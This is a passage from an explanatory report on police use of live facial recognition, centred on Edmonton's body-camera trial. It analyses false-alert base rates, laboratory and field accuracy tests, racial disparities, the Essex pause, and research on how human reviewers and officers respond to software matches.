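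The police prepared a privacy impact assessment, which describes how a project will handle personal information and the risks this creates. McLeod's office received it on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the police announced the trial and the day before it began. The office said its review might not finish before the trial did, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in the Pixel Envy blog post *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*.

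McLeod said the police should have obtained her approval first. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," she told CBC, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. In her view, the law applies to any collection, use or disclosure of personal information, at any phase of testing. The police replied that section 7 of the privacy regulations requires only the "submission" of an assessment and does not require them to wait for feedback before starting a proof of concept.

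These arguments address partly different questions. Privacy law can apply to a pilot without requiring the police to wait for permission, so McLeod's point about exceptions does not settle whether they had to wait. But even if the police were free to start, submitting the assessment would not make the trial lawful.

Henderson said that the police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections, because it was only a proof of concept to collect data for further assessment. That is a reasonable answer to worries about what officers might do with an alert, but a less convincing one to McLeod, whose concern begins with the collection of the data. The September review also suggests that the police could have sent her an assessment well before December.

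Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and a former lawyer in Canada's justice system, argues that the trial had no legal basis. Henderson disagrees. In their assessment, the police acknowledged that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits how they may collect biometric data, but maintained that they could lawfully use facial recognition on body cameras under strict controls. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson calls the project "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she has observed in Canada.

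Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reports that documents CBC obtained raised a further privacy concern, about wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared. McLeod's office was still reviewing the project in mid-April, more than three months after its planned end. The searches on 4 December 2026 found neither the text of the assessment nor any findings from her office.

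## How often would an alert be wrong?

Edmonton's police have published no error rates for their cameras, so any estimate has to start from tests of other systems. These tests usually report how often the software flags someone who is not on the watchlist. The chance that a given alert is wrong, which is what an officer receiving it needs to know, can be more than a thousand times higher than that rate.

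### Two error rates that sound alike

The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whose faces trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police uses. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the rate was 1 in 6,000, according to Computer Weekly.

It is easy to hear "1 in 6,000" and conclude that 5,999 alerts out of 6,000 are right. But the 6,000 are people who walked past, and nearly all of them set off no alert. The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many listed people walked past and how many of them the system found:

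$$\text{share of alerts that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,t}$$

Here *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *f* is the false alert rate, and *t* is the share of listed people the system finds. The top of the fraction represents false alerts and the bottom represents all alerts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 body cameras scan a total of 10,000 faces a day, that *f* is 1 in 6,000 and that *t* is 80%. If one person in 2,000 is listed, the cameras scan five listed people a day and the system finds four. The other 9,995 people set off about 1.7 false alerts, so roughly 30% of alerts are wrong. If only one person in 20,000 is listed, there are 0.4 true alerts a day but still about 1.7 false ones, so roughly 80% of alerts are wrong, even though *f* and *t* have not changed.

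In a six-month trial with fixed cameras at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rate was very low, at less than 1 in 500,000 faces scanned, even though the only alert was wrong.

With a body camera, *p* depends on who is in front of the officer. Police often deal with people they have dealt with before. If one in 50 of the people police are called about were on the watchlist (an invented figure), only about 1% of alerts about them would be wrong. If one in 20,000 bystanders at the same calls were on it, about 80% of alerts about them would be wrong, as before. An officer therefore has much more reason to doubt an alert about a bystander than one about the person the call concerns.

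### What "99.9% accurate" tells an officer

"99.9% accurate" could mean that the software wrongly flags one unlisted person in 1,000. The 50 cameras would then produce ten false alerts a day, as the last two rows below show. An officer who hears the figure may instead think that an alert has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| One in how many is listed? | Listed people found | False alert rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are wrong |
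|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 1 in 6,000 | 4 | 1.7 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 1 in 6,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 6,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 10 | 96% |

One in 1,000 is also the limit the College of Policing suggests for most uses of live facial recognition. A system could stay just under that limit even if most of its alerts to officers were wrong.

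"99.9% accurate" could also mean that the software classifies 99.9% of all faces correctly, which is even less informative. If one person in 2,000 is on the watchlist, software that never raised an alert would still classify 99.95% of faces correctly.

Officers would not quickly correct the misunderstanding through experience. In the first row of the table, each of the 50 wearers would get a true alert about every 12 days and a false one about once a month. A force would have to pool the results from all its cameras and give officers a usable figure, such as "30 of our last 100 alerts were wrong".

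### What the tests measured

The most careful public tests come from the same laboratory. In July and August 2022, 401 people, mostly actors and extras, mixed with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Nearly all of them walked past the fixed cameras about ten times. The laboratory put these people's photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 police custody images to measure how often the software found people who were listed. It then removed their photographs to measure false alerts, since any alert about them would now be wrong.

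NEC's software found 89% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video to test software from Corsight, which supplied the Edmonton trial. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software also found 89%, with a false alert rate of 0.17% on the full watchlist. Corsight scores faces out of 100, and a threshold for one company's software doesn't apply to another's. The laboratory assumed that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the watchlist, which gives a rate of 1 in 5,700 for 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for 1,800.

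By the same arithmetic, Edmonton's list of 7,065 people would produce about one false alert per 14,500 unlisted faces. That assumes one photograph per person, the same threshold, and a body camera that performs as well as a fixed one. There is no published evidence for the assumption about body cameras.

The test conditions made recognition easier. The participants' watchlist photographs were taken the same day, the weather was sunny, and the organisers asked people not to look down at their phones. Even so, the software found between 84% and 93% of the people on the watchlist, depending on the deployment.

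The false alert rates are also less reliable than they look, because they rest on only seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks, all caused by three people. The published averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, setting off an alert on about half her walks. Presumably she looks like someone in one of the custody photographs. If that photograph stayed on the shorter list, the average of 1 in 57,000 would be a poor guide to her own risk. If she lived on the beat of an officer with a face-matching camera, she could set off the same false alert week after week.

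Police figures from real deployments look far better. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts in more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the period as September 2024 to September 2025 and reports 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. The force's newer statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year", or about 1 in 250,000. Greater Manchester Police claim a single misidentification in over a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026).

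These numbers are not directly comparable with the laboratory's. The laboratory knew who every participant was, while a police force can count only the false alerts it discovers. The police figures could therefore miss some errors, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap. The forces' watchlists and thresholds also differ from the laboratory's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ranks facial recognition algorithms from companies around the world. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, an article by two psychologists in Policing Insight, reports that the 16 best now miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when false positives are held at 0.3%. NIST searches still photographs, many of them posed, and its databases are much longer than a police watchlist. On the street, a 0.3% false alert rate would mean 30 false alerts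 a day in the example above, so a force could not simply copy the setting used in those tests.

None of these tests used a moving body camera. The Wichita State researchers did film with one but did not measure false alerts about strangers.

Body cameras take poorer pictures than fixed cameras, so they would probably find fewer listed people. Even if the false alert rate stayed the same, a larger share of alerts would then be wrong. If the cameras in the first row of the table found only 20% of listed people, they would produce one true alert and 1.7 false ones a day, so over 60% of alerts would be wrong. The effect of poor images on the false alert rate is harder to predict. A blurred face often scores low against everyone on the list, which would reduce both true and false alerts, but poor images can also cause false matches.

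### Race, sex and age

*Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) traces unequal error rates to photography. For generations, manufacturers designed colour film to capture light skin, and darker faces lost detail. Developers later trained neural networks on photographs in which white men were overrepresented. A network trained on few Black women's faces tends to produce templates for them that are too alike, so two strangers can get a high similarity score. A threshold that separates white men well may then be too low for Black women.

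The Corsight results show this pattern. The table gives the share of walks that set off a false alert with the 180,000-image watchlist, which is much longer than any police had used in deployments.

| Threshold | Listed people found (all groups) | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 10.24% | 3.14% | 4.34% | 2.00% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 94% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.75% | 0.67% | 0.12% |
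| 50 | 92% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0 | 0.44% | 0 |
| 55 | 89% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0 | 0.22% | 0 |
| 60 | 87% | 0.33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 40, Black women set off a false alert on one in ten walks, and white people on about one in 300. Raising the threshold to 60 removes nearly all false alerts for everyone but misses another 9% of people on the list. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate was 1.77% for people aged 21 to 29 and zero for those under 21, who were also the hardest to find when they were on the list.

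The National Physical Laboratory calls the software "equitable" at settings of 55 and above because the differences between groups there are not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people, none of them white, and the laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference. At 50, where there were 21 false alerts, the difference was significant. The laboratory's verdict at that setting depends on the size of the watchlist, because the false alert rate for Black women would exceed the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 with 18,000 images but not with 1,800.

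The Met's record raises a similar doubt. Eight of its ten false alerts were about Black people, and the force told BBC News that this came from a very small sample and was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on who walked past. If half of the passers-by were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 tries. If 30% were, it would happen about once in 600. (Both figures treat the ten alerts as independent, which they may not be if one person set off several.)

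False alerts also depend on who is on the watchlist, because the software mostly confuses people who look alike. A list of mostly young Black men will produce more false alerts about young Black men. The laboratory's watchlist had equal numbers from each group, so the laboratory's rates don't apply directly to a real watchlist.

The worst published disparity comes from retrospective searches of Britain's Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Those searches used an older algorithm from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. The police also reissued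 their training for the people who check the results.

### The Essex tests and the pause

Essex Police began regularly using Corsight's software on fixed cameras in August 2024. The force's evidence on bias came largely from Corsight, which pointed to American tests from 2022. The force also said it would use a threshold of at least 0.6 to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

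Essex then commissioned its own tests, in which University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras. False alerts were extremely rare. At the force's threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test at the same threshold. Nobody has publicly explained the gap, but it is a reason not to assume that any new camera will match the laboratory figure.

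The system was significantly more likely to find Black participants than others. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe the cameras as more likely to "target" Black people, but the finding concerned people who were on the watchlist. A wanted white man was therefore more likely to walk past unnoticed than a wanted Black man, which is unfair in a different way from stopping innocent Black people more often.

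Essex Police last deployed the system before the pause on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) confirms that the Cambridge results prompted the pause. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) states that Essex had already paused after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, although Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the regulator's audit.

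The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. Three months later, the laboratory reported no significant difference between groups at 55. Essex asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, to interpret the two reports. He advised that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more listed people but raise false alerts by 0.23%, and that the change was "not necessarily worth" it. Essex kept the threshold at 55.

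That 0.23% must refer to the 180,000-image watchlist, because the total false alert rate for a list of 1,800 is only 0.002%. Essex's lists hold roughly 2,000 images. If a deployment scanned 18,000 faces and one in 2,000 was on the list, the lower threshold would add about three false alerts for every extra listed person found, which supports Taylor's advice. But Essex recorded only four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces before the pause (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*), whereas the laboratory's rate for 1,800 images would have produced about 45. If real false alerts are that rare, the lower threshold would instead find three or four more listed people for each extra false alert.

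The force's public explanations are not always reliable. Its website puts the number of faces at "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments, which would make the false alert rate more than 20 times higher. The larger total fits the sizes of the force's recent deployments much better. The website also equates a false alert risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than 1 in 57,000, although 0.2% is 1 in 500. These inconsistencies could leave officers and the public unsure how far to trust an alert.

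Essex Police blames all four false alerts on poor-quality images, and its supplier has since set the system to reject such images automatically. It is unclear whether those images were watchlist photographs or pictures from the street. A strict filter for live pictures might reject much of what a body camera records, reducing false alerts but causing the system to miss many more people on the watchlist.

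Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update reports that, according to Corsight, the first 22 deployments produced 173 alerts from 353,000 faces, with no false matches. Officers intervened after 143 alerts, which usually gave them a chance to check who the person was. For the other 30, the only check may have been an operator's comparison of two pictures.

Essex's own log for one of these deployments shows no incorrect alerts but lists one "incorrect intervention" without explanation. Perhaps the software was right and an officer approached the wrong person. That mistake would be easier to make with a wide-angle camera on the officer's chest.

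## Can an officer tell a right match from a wrong one?

A human check protects people from false alerts only if the person checking can tell two similar-looking strangers apart. Most people are poor at this, and they do worse when software has already given them the wrong answer. Almost all the evidence comes from volunteers and passport staff who compared faces in safe conditions, and none of it comes from body cameras.

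### Matching strangers' faces

People recognise their friends easily, even in bad photographs, and may assume that they are just as good with strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who compare strangers' faces for a living. For each student who came to the desk, an officer saw a photograph on a laptop for ten seconds and had to decide whether it showed that student. The officers rejected 6% of the photographs that did show the student and accepted 14% of those that showed someone else.

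The passport officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but the longer-serving officers were no more accurate than the newer ones. In a second test, which used pairs of photographs, 27 passport officers did no better overall than 38 students, although the officers took longer. White and colleagues suggest that experience didn't help because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Police who reject alerts would often not find out either. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, with some officers scoring 100% on a test and others below 70%, when guessing would give 50%.

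The first test is the closest of these experiments to the situation of the officer at the door, who also compares a living person with a photograph. But it was easier because the photographs were only days old, the passport officers had nothing else to do, and nobody was shouting. The impostors also did not look much like the people they were impersonating, because the researchers had to choose each false photograph from only 17 students.

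### Why false alerts are harder

Before it sends an alert, the software searches the whole watchlist and discards strangers who look obviously different, so the false matches that reach a reviewer are lookalikes.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how accurately people match faces that software has selected as similar. They used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the faces most similar to each applicant's. Participants saw the applicant above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick out the same person or decide that the person was absent. The right person was present half the time.

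| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers, who check about 60 such lists a day, scored slightly below 50%, the score someone would have got by answering "not there" every time. The examiners, who compare faces in detail in suspected fraud cases, did much better, but there were only seven of them and they still got almost a third of the lists wrong.

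An alert that shows one watchlist photograph is simpler to check than a list of eight, so a police reviewer would probably make fewer errors than the participants did. But the participants saw passport photographs, which are posed and well lit. Their task is most like a retrospective search, in which a detective looks through possible matches for a face from CCTV.

Seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to identify faces, scored 76% on the candidate-list test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023). A force could use such people as reviewers, but it could hardly put one on every patrol, which is a point in favour of remote review.

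Facial recognition software makes some mistakes that a person would notice at once, such as matching a man with a woman, and an officer should catch those. The dangerous false alerts are those where the two faces look alike to both the software and the officer.

### How the machine's answer changes a person's

Participants in the passport experiments were not told what the software had concluded about a particular pair, whereas an officer who receives an alert already knows the software's conclusion.

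Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of that knowledge on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers looked at 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, without a time limit, and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time.

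The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The calculation needs two proportions. *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

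The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion, *c*, is the human equivalent of the software's threshold, and a lower *c* means that people need less resemblance before they say "same".

| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs called the same (*H*) | Different-person pairs called the same (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
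|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label made no reliable difference to *d′*, but it shifted the criterion. People who saw a "same person" label could tell two strangers apart about as well as anyone else, yet they accepted the match more readily. The label had the same effect whether it was attributed to a human or a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted other people's judgement less than a computer's.

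This shift is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or against other evidence. Researchers explain it differently. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also found that wrong labels made people less accurate, and suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. In that case, telling officers to look more carefully might solve the problem. But if Howard and colleagues are right, an officer can look carefully and still be too willing to call two faces a match. The unchanged *d′* favours Howard and colleagues' explanation, at least for volunteers with plenty of time.

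Fysh and Bindemann also found that people were generally less accurate when they had to overrule a wrong label than when the system gave no answer. Every alert is in effect a "same person" label, because the software sends nothing when it finds no match. The officer therefore always judges the pair after a suggestion that the faces match. If a remote reviewer has already approved the alert, that approval reinforces the suggestion, and the Maryland results suggest that people give a colleague's verdict as much weight as a computer's.

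The software may sway officers more when the picture is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's answer swayed people more when the faces wore masks. Blurred or badly lit body-camera pictures might have a similar effect, and officers would then rely on the software most when it had the least information about the face.

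### Does the person improve on the machine?

The labels shown to the Maryland volunteers were no more accurate than chance, but modern software is right far more often. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested how people use a system that deserves some trust. Their online participants in Britain first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. For another 84 pairs, 53 of them also saw the system's answers, and the researchers truthfully told them that it would be right 97.6% of the time. The researchers created the system's mistakes by reversing a real system's least confident answers.

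*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) added a time limit. The 129 American participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They answered, saw the system's answer, then gave a final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers in both studies. For each time limit, the paper reports average accuracy for the first and final answers combined, and for the final answers alone. The figures for people alone in the last three rows were therefore calculated by doubling the combined average and subtracting the final-answer average.

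| Study | Time to look | Person alone | Person with the system's answer | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock | No limit | 75% | 83% | 98% |
| Carragher and Hancock, with a similarity score added | No limit | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 seconds | 68% | 80% | 92% |
| Hua and colleagues | 5 seconds | 66% | 79% | 92% |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 seconds | 63% | 78% | 92% |

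The system helped people in every row, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers. They sometimes overruled the system when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the system wrongly labelled two pairs of strangers as matches. Accuracy on these pairs fell by about 15 percentage points among people who saw the system's answer, and by about three among people who did not. In a later experiment, the researchers placed the system's errors on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly by themselves, and participants still failed to correct many of the errors.

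The human check is still worth keeping for police alerts. Overall accuracy counts a missed match and a wrong one equally, and the software can't catch any of its own false alerts, while even a mediocre reviewer can catch some. Suppose that 30 of 100 alerts are false, much as in the first example in the previous section, and that the reviewer performs like the Maryland volunteers who saw a "same person" label, accepting 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones. The reviewer accepts about 50 of the true alerts and seven or eight of the false ones, so the share of wrong matches falls from 30% of all alerts to 13% of those accepted. The reviewer also rejects about 20 alerts for people who really are on the watchlist.

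If 80 of the 100 alerts are false, the same reviewer accepts 20 false alerts and only about 14 true ones, so most of the matches the reviewer approves are wrong. These figures are illustrative, and in practice, a false alert picked from a long watchlist may be harder to spot than the pairs used in Maryland.

The time-pressure study is the most relevant to an officer in the field, since people normally take five or six seconds to compare two faces and the officer may not have that long. Participants changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors. There were only two errors at each time limit, too few to show whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept them.

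When the system was wrong, participants who had initially been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. Both groups had made their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, whereas an officer who receives a camera alert has not yet judged the match.

### Rare errors, scores and flags

Most of these experiments showed participants equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, but real systems may not. People who rarely see a mismatch come to expect a match, and so miss more mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

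Better software could make the human check worse. If nine alerts in ten are right, a reviewer gets used to confirming matches, and the person wrongly identified in the tenth is more likely to suffer as a result. This applies best to a reviewer who handles many alerts in a shift. An officer whose camera produces one alert a fortnight may not form the same habit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

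Mueller and colleagues looked for a way to reduce people's tendency to answer "match". They gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people, along with the output of a system that made no errors on them. A similarity score was shown to 54 participants, while another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match". Those who saw the score treated results close to the threshold more cautiously. The researchers recommend showing the score.

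In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare a picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the 98 looked most like the robber, but the scores did not affect whom they identified. Wrong identifications were split about evenly among the three scores.

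The London and American findings disagree less than they appear to, because the London scores were real and a low one was a reason for doubt, whereas the scores in the American study were meaningless. A score can help only if it is informative and the person reading it knows the threshold. An officer who saw 6,650 on the Metropolitan Police's phone app, without knowing that the threshold was 6,600, might think it was a strong match.

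Stewart and Kukucka's other result is more worrying for cameras that send warnings. In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with details about each candidate's past, again assigned at random and so irrelevant to whose face was in the picture. One candidate was said to have committed similar crimes, one to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one to have served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified somebody, 51% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the Coast Guard veteran.

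A flag such as "violent or assaultive" beside a watchlist photograph could have the same effect. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be for police, because its participants had no training and only 21 passed the attention check. The task with criminal records also used Black faces, while the task with scores used white faces, so race might explain part of the difference between the two results. In addition, an alert usually offers a single candidate to accept or reject. But the result supports the display suggested earlier, which hides the flag until somebody has decided whether the faces match. Stewart and Kukucka would also record any later change to that decision.

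### When two judgements beat one

People and software can match faces more accurately together than either does alone. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research, including work by Phillips and colleagues in 2018, that achieved this by "fusion", in which a person judges the faces without knowing the software's answer and a formula then takes a weighted average of the two judgements. Fusion works because people and software make partly different mistakes, so if one is hesitantly wrong and the other is confidently right, the average is right.

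Much of this advantage disappears when the person sees the software's answer first. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, compares Carragher and Hancock's results with mathematical models of teamwork. According to Mueller and colleagues, the participants did about as well as some of the least efficient models predict.

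Ordinary alerts rule out fusion, because an officer who receives one already knows what the software has found. Where alerts are reviewed at a desk, a police force could avoid this problem by mixing them with decoys, which are pairs of faces that scored below the threshold. The reviewer would rate every pair without knowing which ones had triggered an alert, and the software would then combine the ratings with its scores. Mismatches would be common, which should also keep the reviewer from getting used to accepting matches. However, if half of the pairs were decoys, the reviewer would have half as long for each real alert.

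The officer wearing the camera can't rate decoys in the middle of a call, so their independent contribution has to come from information the software didn't have, such as the man's name or height.

### When the warning mentions a weapon

Participants in the matching experiments only have to answer "same" or "different". An officer responding to an alert also has to decide how to treat the person, and may have read "armed and dangerous" before looking at their face. No published experiment has tested how officers react to a false facial recognition alert with this kind of warning. The closest evidence concerns mistaken information from a dispatcher.

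In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2020) put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator scenario with a person who might or might not have been armed, and randomly varied what the dispatcher told them beforehand. The officers relied heavily on this information when deciding whether to shoot, and wrong information led to significantly more shooting errors.

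*Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, a newspaper report in Inlander, gives figures for a version in which the man pulled out a mobile phone. Of the officers who had heard that he might have a gun, 62% shot him, compared with 6% of those who had heard that he appeared to be holding a phone. Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force* reports a smaller contrast, saying that officers shot "more than twice as often" after a report of a gun, but does not make clear which group they are being compared with.

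Taylor told the magazine that people tend to stick to their first understanding of an event and look for information that confirms it, especially when things happen fast. He expects any advance information about a weapon to influence how officers interpret what a person does next, whatever its source. A facial recognition alert would be one such source. A man told that he resembles someone on a list might well reach into his pocket for his driving licence, and an officer who had been warned about a weapon could think he was reaching for it.

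This does not mean that 62% of officers would shoot after a false "armed" flag. The simulator took every officer to the moment when a man produces an object, and very few real calls get that far. The dispatcher's message also described what the man seemed to be holding at that moment. An officer may reasonably take that more seriously than a watchlist flag, which indicates only that he looks like someone who once had a gun. An alert can also include a warning that the match is uncertain, although a busy officer may notice only the word "armed".

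A false alert could be worse than a dispatcher's mistake in that it can leave officers no time to plan, keep their distance or ask for help. Officers usually hear from a dispatcher on the way to a call, but an alert may arrive after the door has opened.

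## What have officers done with alerts in the street?

There appears to be no published study of officers responding to live facial recognition alerts from their own body cameras. The officers in Edmonton wore the cameras but never saw an alert. Research on related software also seems scarce. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, knew of no published evaluation of AI that analyses the images in police body-camera video, though they were writing about software that describes events, such as an arrest, and could have overlooked a study of face alerts.

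When South Wales Police applied for government money to buy facial recognition, it listed body-worn video as one of six uses it wanted to test, according to Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police’s Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. The evaluation's results, however, come from street cameras and searches of stored images.

The evidence closest to body-worn camera use concerns officers who received alerts from fixed cameras or photographed someone with a phone. They too had to act on a match while the person was nearby, but they usually had colleagues beside them, which many officers wearing cameras do not.

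### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six tests, from the briefings to the stops, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). When the software found a possible match, reviewers in a control room, often a van, compared the two pictures. If they accepted the match, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who stopped the person and checked their identity with documents or a fingerprint scanner.

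The table covers the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed. They left out one repeat alert and three that arrived before officers were in position.

| Trial | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost in the crowd | Stopped, match wrong | Stopped, match right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
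| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **All six** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

Officers tried to stop someone after 26 of the 42 alerts. They reached 22 people, and 14 of them (64%) were not the person on the watchlist.

Newspapers often gave a worse figure. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* by Tony Thompson (2019) reports that four out of five people flagged were innocent. This figure counts all 34 alerts without a confirmed match as errors, but nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the four who disappeared, so some of them may have been on the watchlist.

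The same gap makes it impossible to calculate exactly what share of false alerts the officers caught, but it was at most 53%. If all 16 alerts they rejected were false, they caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts. Some of the 16 were easy to reject because the software had matched people of different sexes or ethnicities.

Reviewers rejected no alerts until the third trial. They accepted the first seven alerts in the table, six of which were wrong, and rejected the eighth because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person in the street. After that, officers did not pursue almost half of the alerts. Fussey and Murray noticed that the reviewers became more confident in their own judgement. Perhaps reviewers needed to see the software make an obvious mistake before they felt free to overrule it, and training could easily include one.

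The Met set the threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended, which left reviewers with many mistakes to catch. In the scores the report lists for Soho and Romford, none of the nine people wrongly stopped scored above 0.60, while six of the eight correct matches did. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and lost two correct matches. That figure is chosen with hindsight, and 37 alerts are too few to set a threshold for future use. Still, a commander who looked at these scores after the first few days could have prevented more wrong stops than the reviewers did.

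### A presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray conclude that officers worked with a "presumption to intervene", meaning that they tended to stop people the system flagged unless something prevented it. They did this even though they heard at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity. At one briefing, however, an officer also told them that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

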